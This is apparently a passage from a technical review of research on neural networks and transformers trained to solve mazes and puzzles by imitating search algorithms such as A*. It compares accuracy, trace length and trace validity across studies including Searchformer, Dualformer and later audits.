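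Such a network can also run for longer at test time than it did in training. This brings no benefit on mazes of the size used in training, where Schwarzschild and colleagues found that recurrent networks, which reuse the same layers, did about as well as networks with the same number of distinct layers. It does help on larger mazes. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* (2021), recurrent networks trained on small mazes with 20 iterations solved about half of the large ones, and more than 70 percent when run for five more iterations.

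*End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) extended this much further. Earlier networks of this type lost the solution if they ran for too long. Bansal and colleagues fed the original maze back into the network at every iteration. They also trained the network to improve on partial solutions taken from a random point in its own computation, so that it could not rely on counting iterations. After training only on 9×9 mazes, with at most 30 iterations, these networks solved 97 percent of 59×59 mazes on average. Without the training on partial solutions, they solved 83 percent, and without the repeated maze input, they failed at this size. On 201×201 mazes they solved 74 of 100, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel.

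After 50 iterations, Bansal and colleagues also replaced the network's internal features with those from a different maze. The network recovered and solved the maze in its input. It also recovered when they set all the features to zero. The final answer therefore does not depend on the particular steps that came before, which is also true of a search that restates its complete state at each step.

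These networks learned from 50,000 mazes without intermediate states, while procedure cloning needed at most 40 mazes. The mazes and the tasks differ, so the ratio means little, but training on search states seems to require much less data. The search states also determine which algorithm the network learns. Without them, the network can learn any procedure that gives the right answers in training.

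In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) investigated which procedure Bansal and colleagues' network had learned. The training mazes had no loops, and the start was always a dead end. The network solved all 100 test mazes of the same kind at every size up to 99×99 when it ran for 3,000 iterations. But when the start could have several open neighbours, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100 to 72 percent. Accuracy also fell rapidly once the mazes had loops, and running the network for more than 30 iterations did not help.

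On mazes with loops, the network made the same mistakes as dead-end filling, which leaves loops in place. Knutson and colleagues ran the network and the algorithm on 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops, and they gave identical outputs on 98.8 percent, including many where both were wrong. The match is not complete, because true dead-end filling can handle a start with several open neighbours. Still, the network had evidently learned something close to a real algorithm that works at any size, but only on the kind of maze its training generator produced. Testing it only on mazes that need longer searches would have made it look like a general maze solver.

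Knutson and colleagues then trained new networks on 9×9 mazes with some loops. Even a 1 percent chance of opening each wall raised accuracy sharply across their test mazes. But as loops became more common in training, the networks extrapolated less well to larger mazes, and their outputs no longer matched any algorithm the researchers could identify.

Two later studies examined how these networks behave as they run. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) reports a new test of the released network on 32 mazes per size. A pixel's answer settled after 6.2 iterations on average in 9×9 mazes and after 19.7 in 33×33 mazes, as one would expect if information spreads across the grid step by step. The undisturbed network solved all the 9×9 mazes, but it solved none when each pixel was frozen once its answer had settled. Settled pixels apparently still pass on information that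 others need. *DART* (Tran, Phung and colleagues, 2026) reports that recurrent solvers often remain unstable on harder problems. Tran, Phung and colleagues added a second network that learns to distinguish the solver's outputs from slightly blurred correct solutions, and trained the solver to make the two harder to tell apart. This made accuracy steadier from one iteration to the next.

### A transformer that redraws the maze

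*Planning with Transformers* (July 2026) combines snapshots with a transformer of roughly 12 million parameters. Its method, Chain of Computation, runs the transformer in a loop with an external memory called a structured context window. At each step the transformer receives only one block of that memory, however long the search has been running.

For mazes, the memory is a stack, and each block is a complete drawing of the maze with the agent (X), the path that led to it (O) and the goal (G). A program takes the top drawing off the stack and gives it to the transformer, which outputs a new drawing for each cell the agent could enter next, in the order down, right, up, left. In the 3×3 maze, the second step would be:

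```
taken off the stack     first output     second output
      O  #  .             O  #  .           O  #  .
      X  .  .             O  .  .           O  X  .
      .  G  #             X  G  #           .  G  #
```

The program puts the outputs on the stack with the first on top, so the depth-first search follows one branch to its end. At a dead end the transformer outputs nothing, and the program backtracks just by taking the next drawing from the stack. When the agent reaches the goal, the marked path in the drawing is the plan.

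The 120 training mazes have no loops, with 40 at each of three grid sizes. The test used 10 start–goal pairs in each of the 45 unseen mazes.

| Grid | Unseen mazes | Searches | Mean drawings per search | Searches solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11×11 | 15 | 150 | 26 | 150 |
| 21×21 | 15 | 150 | 107 | 150 |
| 31×31 | 15 | 150 | 242 | 149 |

At the largest size, the transformer produced about 36,000 drawings of 961 cells each with few accumulated errors, and only one search failed.

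As with procedure cloning, though, each step is small, because the output differs from the input in only two cells. The input encoding also gives every cell's row and column and marks the agent's cell and its four neighbours, so the transformer does not have to learn where changes can occur. It still has to determine which of the four neighbours are open and copy everything else exactly.

Comparison with the baseline, Qwen3.5-9B, does not isolate the value of the snapshots either. This general language model is about 778 times larger and received instructions and at most one example, but no training on the task. It solved no searches, whether in the same loop or with the whole history in its context, and usually made an error in the first step.

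The paper's ablations use other puzzles. In BlocksWorld, the task is to restack blocks, and in the Pancake puzzle, it is to sort a stack by flipping its top part. In both, training used a fixed number of starting arrangements for each problem size. With 500 per size, the transformer solved every test problem. With 30, it solved 92 percent of 40-block problems and 82 percent of 40-pancake problems, and with five it solved no 40-block or 40-pancake problems.

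The experiments on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle are more relevant to mazes. In the original version, the transformer also had to output the address of the memory block to read next. Average success was 92 percent when 5 percent of the possible steps were missing from training, and 41 percent when half were missing. Most failures came from errors in address arithmetic. With a stack, which needs no addresses, the transformer solved all instances with up to 20 disks, even though 15 percent of the distinct steps were missing from training. The maze version also uses a stack, so the program, not the transformer, stores where to resume.

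The maze model fails on open maps, according to the paper, because the transformer has not learned a sufficiently general model of a map and because the search keeps no record of all the cells it has visited. A drawing shows only the current path, so after backtracking the search can enter the same cells again by another route. A loop-free maze has no other route to them, but an open 6×6 room has 1,262,816 paths between opposite corners that never repeat a cell, and even a flawless execution could waste a great deal of time exploring them. The arrays of Yang and colleagues avoid this problem because they record every cell the search has reached.

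### Snapshots compared with running logs

*Planning with Transformers* proves a theorem that favors snapshots over logs that grow with every step. With snapshots, the probability of failure after very many steps is at least ε/(c + ε), where ε is the probability of an error in one step when the context contains only relevant text, and c is the highest probability that a wrong state becomes right again by accident. With a growing log, irrelevant tokens take up more and more of the transformer's attention, and the error per step rises towards 1 − 1/V, the rate of random guessing among V tokens. This raises the bound to (1 − 1/V)/(c + 1 − 1/V). If c = 0, both bounds equal 1, and the two formats differ only in how soon they fail.

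How soon depends on an assumption in the proof. For a choice between two tokens, the error after t steps is

ε_t = Φ( Φ⁻¹(ε) / √(1 + ρt / (r·e^{2Δ})) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, r is the number of relevant tokens, ρ is the number of irrelevant tokens added per step, and Δ is the gap between their attention scores. Take ε = 0.001, 20 relevant tokens, and 300 steps that add five tokens each. If Δ is 2, the error rises from 0.1 to 2.2 percent. If Δ is 5, it only rises to 0.102 percent. A transformer that separates relevant from irrelevant text sharply would hardly suffer at this length. The proof also covers only a single attention layer and treats all older text as irrelevant. In an A* log, a cell created a thousand tokens ago may be the next one to close, so the difficulty is partly one of finding old information and not just of ignoring it.

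Snapshots avoid that difficulty but require much more text. An average search on a 31×31 grid produces 242 snapshots, which together contain about 233,000 cells. A log with two five-token lines for each of those 242 positions would take about 2,400 tokens. *Planning with Transformers* attributes the declining accuracy of Searchformer, which Lehnert and colleagues trained on A* logs, to that model's growing context. However, the paper's maze experiment does not train the same transformer on both snapshots and logs.

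## Imitating the full log of A*

Lehnert and colleagues nevertheless got transformers to reproduce A* logs of thousands of tokens without a mistake, which is the strongest early evidence that traces can teach search. In their models, an encoder reads the maze and a decoder writes the trace and the plan. They trained versions with 15, 46 and 175 million parameters from scratch, for 400,000 steps of 16 sequences each, and trained solution-only models in the same way. Most results are averages over five training runs.

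No test task appears in the training data, but all the test mazes come from the same generator as the training mazes, with the same settings, and their A* traces are about as long.

### Thousands of tokens without an error

On the dataset with fixed tie-breaking, Lehnert and colleagues scored the models by exact match, so a single wrong token in the trace or the plan counted as a failure. Solution-only models had to match only the much shorter plan. The trace-trained models still passed on more than 90 percent of the test mazes. For responses of 2,000 tokens, a 90 percent pass rate means about one error in 19,000 tokens.

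The trace contains every dead end that A* explored, in the order it explored them, so a model cannot reproduce it from a good guess about the route. It has to choose the right open cell for every "close" line. A model that does this without error in a new maze has carried out A* on that maze, however its layers implement the steps. It might still fail in a different kind of maze, for example if it can find the right open cell only while the open list is about as long as in training.

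Lehnert and colleagues were surprised that errors did not compound, and they credit attention, which lets the decoder look back at everything it has written. This explanation seems incomplete, because attention gives the decoder equal access to its earlier mistakes. In the mazes that passed, the decoder made no errors that could have compounded.

### Fewer mazes, but not less text

On the dataset with random tie-breaking, Lehnert and colleagues counted a maze as solved if any of 64 sampled plans was a shortest route, regardless of its trace. Valmeekam and colleagues object that this line of work never analysed whether the generated traces were correct. Exact match does check traces, but only for the first group of models. A later audit by Valmeekam and colleagues found that some correct plans followed invalid traces.

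Under the 64-sample rule, even the smallest trace-trained models beat solution-only models, especially with 100,000 training mazes or fewer. They beat a larger solution-only model with only a tenth as many training sequences. The size of the trace-trained models mattered only with the smallest training set (50,000 sequences).

The tenfold saving is only in the number of mazes. Traces make the responses 10 to 100 times longer, so a tenth as many sequences still contain at least as many tokens. Each model's training also repeated each of 100,000 tasks 64 times, so the solution-only models could easily have memorised plans. The gap also depends on the training objective, since Nolte later beat the trace-trained models with a model that writes no trace and learns to predict several steps ahead.

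The gap widens as mazes grow. Su and colleagues trained 15-million-parameter models on 100,000 of the same tasks and tested them on 1,000 unseen mazes, again with 64 samples per maze:

| Grid | Solution-only: shortest route found | Full traces: shortest route found | Mean trace length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15×15 | 72.0% | 94.6% | 495 tokens |
| 20×20 | 56.3% | 98.3% | 851 tokens |
| 25×25 | 39.7% | 95.2% | 1,208 tokens |
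| 30×30 | 30.0% | 93.3% | 1,538 tokens |

Accuracy hardly drops when the traces become three times as long, as one would expect if the model executes the search in its trace with few errors. But the 64-sample rule hides some unreliability. When Su and colleagues required at least three of the 64 plans to be shortest routes, the trace-trained model's score on 30×30 mazes fell from 93.3 to 82.4 percent. So in about one maze in nine, only one or two of the 64 plans were shortest routes.

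### Teaching the model to write shorter traces

Lehnert and colleagues trained their models further to write shorter traces than A*, and called the resulting models Searchformer. They did this on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked docks. The worker cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. Each puzzle has two boxes and two docks on a 7×7 grid. Some A* traces ran to almost 100,000 tokens, but they kept only puzzles with sequences of at most 10,000 tokens, which removed the hardest searches from both training and testing.

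Their method, search dynamics bootstrapping, works as follows:

1. Train a model on A* traces with random tie-breaking, so that it can write different traces for the same puzzle.
2. Sample 32 responses for each training puzzle.
3. Take the shortest response that ends in an optimal plan. If it is shorter than the puzzle's current training sequence, use it as the replacement. Otherwise keep the old sequence.
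4. Train the model for another 10,000 steps on the new dataset.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the improved model.

Lehnert and colleagues ran three rounds with the 46-million-parameter model. They tested all models on 200 unseen puzzles and counted a puzzle as solved if any of 64 plans was optimal:

| Training | Parameters | Solved optimally |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 46 million | 86.8% |
| Solutions only | 747 million | 92.2% |
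| A* traces | 46 million | 90.8% |
| A* traces | 175 million | 93.2% |
| One round of bootstrapping | 46 million | 93.5% |
| Two rounds | 46 million | 93.4% |
| Three rounds | 46 million | 93.7% |

The improvement from 90.8 to 93.7 percent is about six puzzles, and nearly all of it came in the first round. The lead over the largest solution-only model is three puzzles. The Sokoban results are therefore much weaker evidence for the value of traces than the maze results are.

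The traces, by contrast, became shorter in every round. After three rounds, they were on average 26.8 percent shorter than those of A*, counting only responses that ended in an optimal plan. Lehnert and colleagues measured length in tokens, although they describe the reduction as fewer search steps. They also plotted the lengths for each puzzle and found that the reduction was not confined to easy puzzles.

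Su and colleagues repeated the bootstrapping and found a smaller effect. Their model's traces averaged 3,600 tokens before bootstrapping and 3,785, 3,507 and 3,283 after one, two and three rounds, so the final reduction was 9 percent. They averaged over all 64 responses, including those with wrong plans, and had trained the original model for ten times as many steps. The two percentages are therefore not directly comparable, but the reduction evidently depends on the training and on which responses are averaged.

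### A better search or a better guess?

A* relies on a heuristic that estimates the distance to the goal. The heuristic in the Sokoban data pairs each box with the closest dock and adds up the Manhattan distances. It ignores walls and the worker's own walking, and it can pair both boxes with the same dock. A model that learned a better estimate could skip many states. *A Differentiable Loss Function for Learning Heuristics in A\** (2022) proves that A* explores only states on the optimal path if its learned heuristic satisfies the training criterion perfectly.

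Traces can also get shorter without a better heuristic. In the 3×3 maze from the first section, A* reaches a tie between the goal and (1,1) after closing (0,0). If it takes the goal, the trace has 45 tokens. If it takes (1,1), it writes two more lines and the trace has 55. Breaking this tie correctly therefore makes the trace 18 percent shorter with the same heuristic. Bootstrapping favors lucky tie-breaks because it keeps the shortest of 32 samples. But to break ties correctly and reliably on new puzzles, the model has to predict which of the tied states leads to the goal.

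A model could also save tokens by leaving out lines of the trace. Bootstrapping checks only the response's length and final plan, so a trace with gaps can pass. Su and colleagues observed that Searchformer's shorter traces were "sketching the search process".

Lehnert and colleagues compared only the lengths of the traces, but checking which states the traces contain could distinguish these explanations. Let C be the length of the shortest plan. A* must close every state with f below C before it closes the goal, so tie-breaking affects only states with f equal to C. If Searchformer's traces contained all the states below C, lucky tie-breaking would explain the saving. If some were missing, the model would either be using a better estimate or not writing down everything it computes.

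The states below C also matter because closing them proves that no shorter plan exists. A search that skips them may still find the best plan. *A Training Data Recipe to Accelerate A\* Search with Language Models* (2024) notes that a heuristic that overestimates costs removes A\*'s guarantee of finding the best solution but does not necessarily make the solution worse. In *TransPath* (2022), an ordinary search program used a neural network's predictions on grid maps. This cut the number of explored cells by up to a factor of four in many cases, but the program did not always return a shortest route.

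How well a model can learn such estimates seems to depend on the size of the search space. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (2026) fine-tuned language models on A* traces for logical proofs, including traces from a version of A* that used the true remaining cost as its heuristic. Training on these traces made proofs more efficient on the smaller of two benchmarks. On the other, which had a much larger search space, the models gained efficiency but lost accuracy, and the paper concludes that the true heuristic is probably hard to learn there.

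Searchformer's shorter searches are therefore probably due in good part to learned guessing. Guessing well is a legitimate part of planning, but guesses learned from one generator's puzzles may fail on others, whereas the rules of A* would still work. So the bootstrapped models are weaker evidence of a general procedure than the maze models that reproduced A* exactly.

### Dualformer and the parts of a trace that matter

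Dualformer, the model that Su and colleagues trained on randomly shortened traces, tests how much of the trace a model needs. Each time a maze came up in training, the probabilities were:

| What the model sees | Probability for mazes |
|---|---|
| The complete trace | 45% |
| No "close" lines | 16.7% |
| No "close" lines and no costs | 16.7% |
| The same, with 30 percent of the "create" lines also missing | 16.7% |
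| Only the plan | 5% |

On 30×30 mazes, Dualformer was more accurate than the model trained on complete traces, and its traces were 44 percent shorter. When Su and colleagues let Dualformer either write a trace or skip it, it scored 96.6 percent and wrote traces more often for larger mazes and ones with more walls.

Removing lines was not the main reason for the higher accuracy. Su and colleagues also trained models on a simple mixture of complete traces and bare plans. These are the results for 30×30 mazes under the 64-sample rule:

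| Training data | Accuracy with a trace | Mean trace length | Accuracy without a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete traces only | 93.3% | 1,538 | – |
| 10 percent bare plans | 97.7% | 1,720 | 76.9% |
| 40 percent bare plans | 64.3% | 1,854 | 43.4% |
| Dualformer | 97.6% | 854 | 80.0% |
| Bare plans only | – | – | 30.0% |

A model trained on a mixture with 10 percent bare plans does as well as Dualformer when both generate a trace, and nearly as well when neither does. The main effect of dropping lines is to halve the length of the trace. Too many bare plans hurt performance, even though a training set with 40 percent bare plans still contains 60,000 complete traces.

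Dropping lines from the training traces does no harm. A "close" line records which cell A* has chosen to explore, and A* bases that choice on the costs. Yet a variant that trained on half complete traces and half traces without "close" lines, some of them also without costs, reached 98.1 percent. Valmeekam and colleagues class such truncated traces as semantically invalid. The traces do break the rules of A*, but every remaining line is true of the maze and in the right order. The result suggests that the network does some of A*'s bookkeeping in its layers and needs the text only for the rest.

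Su and colleagues also varied the share of wall cells. They trained a model on 20×20 mazes with 30 to 50 percent walls and tested it on 50 mazes at each density. The model found a shortest route in 97 to 100 percent of mazes within the training range and in 68 percent of those with 60 percent walls. It found no route of any length in the mazes with 10 or 20 percent walls, although a working search should solve such open mazes easily.

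Su and colleagues suspect that the prompts, which list the walls, were too short for the model. But the same model solved most rectangular mazes, including every 20×10 maze in the test. If the prompts for the 20×10 mazes list only the walls inside the rectangle, they contain 60 to 100 walls at the training densities, compared with 80 for a 20×20 maze with 20 percent walls. Prompt length alone would then not explain the failure, and the open space may be the problem.

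### Search traces in a number game

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) applied the same idea to Countdown, a game in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. They wrote 12 search programs, variants of breadth-first and depth-first search with two simple heuristics, and used them to produce 500,000 traces, only 57 percent of which reach the target. A 250-million-parameter transformer trained on these traces solved 51.27 percent of problems with new input numbers, while a model trained on 500,000 correct solutions solved 25.73 percent. The pattern was similar for targets that neither model had seen in training.

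The traces were mostly sound, with errors in 0.8 percent of the explored states and about two arithmetic errors per trace. The traces did not closely follow any of the 12 programs. The states the model visited matched those of the most similar program with a score of 0.57, where 1 means identical sets.

Gandhi and colleagues then trained the model further on its own correct traces, or by reinforcement learning with a reward for short, correct ones. Accuracy rose by five to six points. The improved models solved about 36 percent of the training problems that the assigned search program had failed to solve, but another of the 12 programs could have solved many of these. The models solved about 4 percent of the problems that none of the 12 programs had solved, which is a better measure of how far they went beyond their training data.

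A trace also gives the model far more computation than a bare solution, and Gandhi and colleagues did not correct for this. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) let a solution-only model make many attempts, until it had used as much computation as a model that writes one long trace. The solution-only model did better on Countdown at every level of computation tested, but the trace-trained model did better on hard Sudoku puzzles, which take many more steps to solve.

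On Countdown, the trace-trained model copied the weaknesses of the depth-first search that produced its training traces. It made many mistakes on the same problems, and a larger network did not help. The solution-only model usually needed fewer than ten attempts. After reinforcement learning, the trace-trained model solved nearly 70 percent of the problems, compared with 57 percent for depth-first search.

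The maze experiments include no such comparison at equal compute. Lehnert and colleagues gave both kinds of model 64 attempts, although each attempt with a trace uses at least ten times as many tokens as one without. Extra attempts would probably help a solution-only model less in mazes than in Countdown, because its maze answers hardly vary. Su and colleagues found that the solution-only model's 64 attempts at a 30×30 maze contained on average fewer than two different correct plans. Qin and colleagues also note that shortest-path problems, unlike Countdown, have optimal search strategies to imitate, so copying a search algorithm is less of a disadvantage for a maze model.

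### Five searches of the same maze

*Library of Layers (LoL)*, from November 2026, tests whether one network can learn several search algorithms. Its training data, described in the first section, contain five solutions to each maze. Each trace lists cells in the order the algorithm visits or fills them. The network has 360 million parameters. Its layers have no fixed order, and a small component called a router chooses which layer to apply next. Only the router receives input indicating which algorithm the trace should follow.

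The network solved close to 100 percent of unseen mazes when the router had this information. In a second test, the researchers hid the information and forced the network to apply its layers in the order typical of one algorithm. It then wrote that algorithm's trace with nearly 100 percent accuracy. A trace counted as correct only if every step was legal and followed the chosen algorithm, and the trace led to the right solution. This is a far stricter rule than requiring one good plan out of 64.

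Memorized traces cannot explain this result, because an 8×8 lattice has about 10²⁶ loop-free mazes by the matrix-tree formula, and training covered only 7.2 million. The network must compute the order of exploration for each new maze, and the order of its layers determines which algorithm it follows.

However, the test mazes come from the same generator as the training mazes, and none has a loop. A network could therefore produce all five kinds of trace perfectly without learning to compare two routes to the same place.

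## Checking A* imitators on other kinds of maze and on longer searches

Lehnert and colleagues tested their A* imitators only on mazes from the generator that produced the training data. Researchers at Arizona State University have since trained similar models, tested them on other generators and on longer searches, and checked the traces as well as the plans. Valmeekam and colleagues took the architecture of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open language model, and cut its vocabulary to 944 tokens, which left about 380 million parameters. They trained it from random weights on 500,000 mazes on 30×30 grids, each with a correct A* trace. Training ran for 250,000 steps with eight mazes per step, or four passes through the data.

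### Five generators, two training sets

One model learned from Wilson mazes, which have no loops, and another from random-wall mazes of the kind used for Searchformer. Each attempted 1,000 new mazes from each of five generators, and any legal route to the goal counted as correct:

| Test mazes | Wilson-trained: correct plans | Random-wall-trained: correct plans | Random-wall-trained: valid traces among correct plans |
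|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 79.9% | 40.8% | 89.0% |
| Kruskal | 83.2% | 44.6% | 93.0% |
| Randomised depth-first | 54.0% | 19.9% | 85.4% |
| Drunkard's Walk | 0% | 62.1% | 85.2% |
| Random walls | 0% | 56.2% | 81.1% |

The Wilson-trained model's scores on Kruskal and Wilson mazes differ by only three points, which could be chance. Its lower score on depth-first mazes is harder to explain, because Wilson's algorithm can produce any loop-free maze, so every depth-first maze could in principle have appeared in training. A model that ran A* equally well everywhere would score the same on both kinds. One possible cause is that depth-first mazes have long corridors, which lead to high path costs. Each cost is a separate token, so the model has to learn individually that c231 follows c230, and such high costs probably appear less often in Wilson mazes.

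The random-wall-trained model's results make it less safe to conclude from the two zeros that the Wilson-trained model never learned to search. The random-wall-trained model has the same architecture and trace format, yet it solves some mazes from every generator, and it solves more Drunkard mazes than random-wall mazes. The zeros are therefore due to something missing from the Wilson training mazes, which could be loops, open space or prompts of different lengths. The random-wall-trained model had trained on prompts of varying length, and Wilson prompts were hardly longer than the longest of those. An experimenter could separate these causes by opening one wall in a Wilson maze and filling in the tip of a dead end, which would add a loop but keep the number of walls the same.

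The accuracies also depend heavily on the training run. A second random-wall model, with different initial weights, solved 64.9 percent of random-wall mazes, compared with 56.2 percent for the first, and the differences elsewhere were smaller. An earlier version of the paper reported 31.9 percent on Wilson mazes for a model trained on 500,000 of them for 200,000 steps. The 79.9 percent therefore does not show how well such a network could learn at best.

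Valmeekam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with A* traces in structured English. It solved 100 percent of new Wilson mazes, 99.9 percent of Kruskal mazes and 99.3 percent of depth-first mazes, and every correct plan came after a valid trace. Learning from Wilson mazes therefore does not always lead to trouble with depth-first mazes. The model solved 53.4 percent of Drunkard mazes, and about a third of those correct plans came after a valid trace. That is roughly 180 valid traces in 1,000 mazes with loops, although none of the fine-tuning mazes had loops. On mazes with random walls, the model solved only 6 percent. It may have encountered A* or maze puzzles before fine-tuning, so its results are weak evidence of what Wilson traces alone can teach.

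### Where the searches go wrong

The trace checker keeps its own open and closed lists and applies each generated line to them. If any line is malformed, it labels the whole response a parsing error and examines it no further. Otherwise it reports the first illegal step, because one mistake can make many later lines illegal too. These are the results for both models trained from scratch:

| First error | Wilson-trained | Random-wall-trained |
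|---|---|---|
| A line is malformed (parsing error) | 35.8% | 31.1% |
| Closes a cell that is not on the open list | 10.2% | 18.0% |
| Searches legally, but the plan does not match the trace | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| Explores a wall cell | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Never closes the goal | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Closes a cell twice | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Creates a cell not adjacent to the last closed one | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| No error | 42.6% | 39.7% |

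The unrounded percentages are all multiples of 0.02, so they apparently pool the 5,000 responses to mazes from all five generators. On the same mazes, the Wilson-trained model's average plan accuracy is 43.4 percent, barely more than the 42.6 percent of responses without any error. Its plan was therefore correct about 84 percent of the time after a legal search, but only about 2 percent after a faulty one. For the random-wall-trained model, the figures are about 86 and 10 percent.

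This connection is much closer than the "loose correlation" that Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) infer from these experiments in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*. It does not prove that the model uses the trace to produce the plan, since some mazes may make both the trace and the plan easier to get right.

The mismatches give more support to the view of Valmeekam and colleagues. About one in six of the Wilson-trained model's legal searches ended in a plan that did not match the trace, which they interpret as a lack of faithfulness. But reading a plan off the trace is itself difficult. A* recovers the plan by working back from the goal, while the model has to write it from the start, and the trace does not label each cell's parent. Before writing the first turn, the model must work out which branch of the recorded search reached the goal,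 possibly hundreds of lines later. It may therefore use the trace and still write the wrong plan.

Parsing errors are the largest category and the least informative. A response that follows A* correctly for 3,000 tokens and then garbles a line counts the same as one that is nonsense from the start. Mazes with loops must account for at least half of the Wilson-trained model's parsing errors, because its unsolved loop-free mazes make up only 17 percent of the pool. So on mazes with loops, where the model fails completely, the checker mostly can't identify the step where the search first went wrong.

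Some of these responses probably reached the model's limit of 32,000 tokens and stopped in the middle of a line. A response that long must have departed from A* well before the end, because a correct trace is much shorter. A loop-free maze on this grid has 449 free cells, and A* creates and closes each at most once, so its trace has at most about 4,500 tokens. Even a grid without walls would need only about 9,000.

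### Longer searches

To test longer searches, Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on A* traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. It solved 67.8 percent of new mazes with traces in this range. Accuracy fell to 35.0 percent on mazes with somewhat longer traces and to 16.2 percent on the hardest group, whose traces approach 4,500 tokens. The share of correct plans that followed a valid trace fell from 87.9 to 51.8 percent.

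A model that runs A* with occasional errors should also do worse on longer searches, but not by this much. If every token had the same chance of being wrong, the score within the training range would correspond to about 1.8 fatal errors per 10,000 tokens. The model should then solve about 52 percent of mazes with traces of 3,750 tokens and 47 percent of those with 4,250, roughly the midpoints of the two harder groups. Both observed scores are close to what we would expect if the error rate stayed at 1.8 up to token 3,500 and then rose about tenfold. This rough calculation suggests that the model learned a procedure that works within its training range and breaks down soon beyond it. It doesn't show whether the cause is the unfamiliar position in the text, the longer open list or the higher costs.

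The fall in trace validity also looks different when expressed as a share of all mazes:

| | Training range | Hardest group |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plan, valid trace | 59.6% | 8.4% |
| Correct plan, invalid trace | 8.2% | 7.8% |
| Wrong plan | 32.2% | 83.8% |

The model solves about 8 percent of mazes despite a faulty trace, whether the search is long or short. Accuracy falls on longer searches almost entirely because valid traces disappear. This is what one would expect if most correct solutions depended on a valid trace, and a few mazes could be solved in some other way or despite a harmless error in the trace.

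Training on traces did worse in a Sokoban experiment in the earlier version of the paper. Models trained on 50,000 puzzles were tested on new ones with longer solutions than the training average. The solution-only model solved 18.1 percent of them. The trace-trained model solved 1.1 percent, and none of its correct plans came with a valid trace. These puzzles were harder than average but not necessarily outside the training range, so the trace-trained model had probably never learned the search.

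### The audit of Searchformer's released models

Valmeekam and colleagues ran their checker on the 15-to-175-million-parameter maze models that Lehnert and colleagues had released. They examined 6,400 responses from each of five training runs per size. At every size, a significant number of correct plans followed invalid traces. The test mazes were new but came from the same generator as the training mazes, so a change of generator cannot explain this result.

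The audit may be consistent with the finding that models trained with fixed tie-breaking reproduced 90 percent of traces without a wrong token. Its total of 6,400 probably comes from 64 samples for each of 100 mazes, as in the tests with random tie-breaking. A model that samples its tokens at random will sometimes pick an unlikely one, even if its most probable continuation is correct. The audit therefore mainly shows that a correct plan from such a model does not guarantee a correct search.

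Errors in the training data explain little of this. The audit also found errors in the original dataset's traces, but in fewer than 1 percent of them. Valmeekam and colleagues wrote their own A* program to keep such errors out of their training sets.

### Does the length of a trace reflect the difficulty of the maze?

A* produces a longer trace when a maze requires more search, so a model that executes A* should do the same. *Performative Thinking?* (Palod, Stechly and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a 380-million-parameter model trained on 500,000 Wilson mazes. The model solved 80 percent of new Wilson mazes but only five of 100 mazes with no obstacles, each an empty 22×22-cell room surrounded by a wall four cells thick. On some of the easiest tasks, it kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit. In the other tests, its trace lengths visibly followed those of A* on Wilson mazes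 but not on random-wall mazes.

Palod and colleagues conclude that the length of a trace depends on how close a maze is to the training data, not on how hard it is. They attribute the agreement between the model's trace lengths and those of A* on Wilson mazes to "approximate recall". On new Wilson mazes, Valmeekam and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between the two lengths, but a Pearson correlation of only 0.40. The Spearman coefficient compares rankings, so it is near 1 if the model writes longer traces for mazes that require more search. The Pearson coefficient measures how well the lengths fit a straight line, and a few extreme values can greatly lower it.

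A few overlong traces can sharply lower the Pearson correlation while barely changing the Spearman correlation. Suppose A*'s traces for 1,000 mazes average 2,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 1,000. The model matches every length exactly, except in six mazes chosen at random, where it generates 32,000 tokens. The Pearson correlation is then about 0.4 and the Spearman correlation about 0.99. A model that matched A*'s trace lengths almost perfectly but occasionally failed to stop would therefore produce the reported pair of values.

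Within the training distribution, then, trace length does reflect the difficulty of the maze. Recall of stored mazes cannot explain this, because the test layouts are new and the length of a search depends on the details of each one. The claim that length is unrelated to difficulty holds mainly for unfamiliar kinds of maze. For those mazes, the claim adds little to the accuracy figures, since the model solves no random-wall mazes and there is no particular reason to expect a failed search to be the right length.

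The failure on empty rooms is still striking, and a published example suggests a possible cause. The start is at (18,11) and the goal is four moves away at (15,12). A* closes the start and creates its four neighbours, then closes (17,11) and creates three more cells, including (17,12). Next it closes (18,12), which is also adjacent to (17,12), but it does not create (17,12) again because that cell is already on the open list. This never happens in a maze without loops, where the only neighbour the search has already reached is the one it came from. A model trained on Wilson mazes, which have no loops, can therefore follow the simpler rule of creating every free neighbour except that one.

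In an empty room, that rule would add the same cells repeatedly, by different routes. If the goal were seven columns and seven rows away, which is about average for these rooms, the search would write more than 9,000 "close" lines before reaching it. Those lines alone would take 47,000 tokens. A model following this rule would therefore search loop-free mazes perfectly but reach the token limit in an empty room. Textbooks call this procedure tree search, as opposed to graph search, which keeps track of repeated states. We don't know whether the model does this, but repeated "create" lines in its traces would reveal it.

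The rooms also require A* to search, even though a person sees the route at once. In the example, A* closes all eight cells of the rectangle between start and goal, because they tie on f and it takes the oldest first. With the same tie-breaking, it would close about 69 cells in an average room, and all 484 if start and goal were in opposite corners. A faithful imitator of this program would also have to carry out that search.

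### Style without mechanism, or a fragile procedure?

Kambhampati and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that the traces look like a search but are not one. In their view, the model benefits from having a consistent pattern to fit in its training data, and it is a mistake to read the trace as a record of the computation. Their case rests partly on models trained with swapped traces, which can do well even though their traces are unrelated to the maze. Among the experiments with correct traces, the mismatched plans and the behaviour in empty rooms best support their interpretation.

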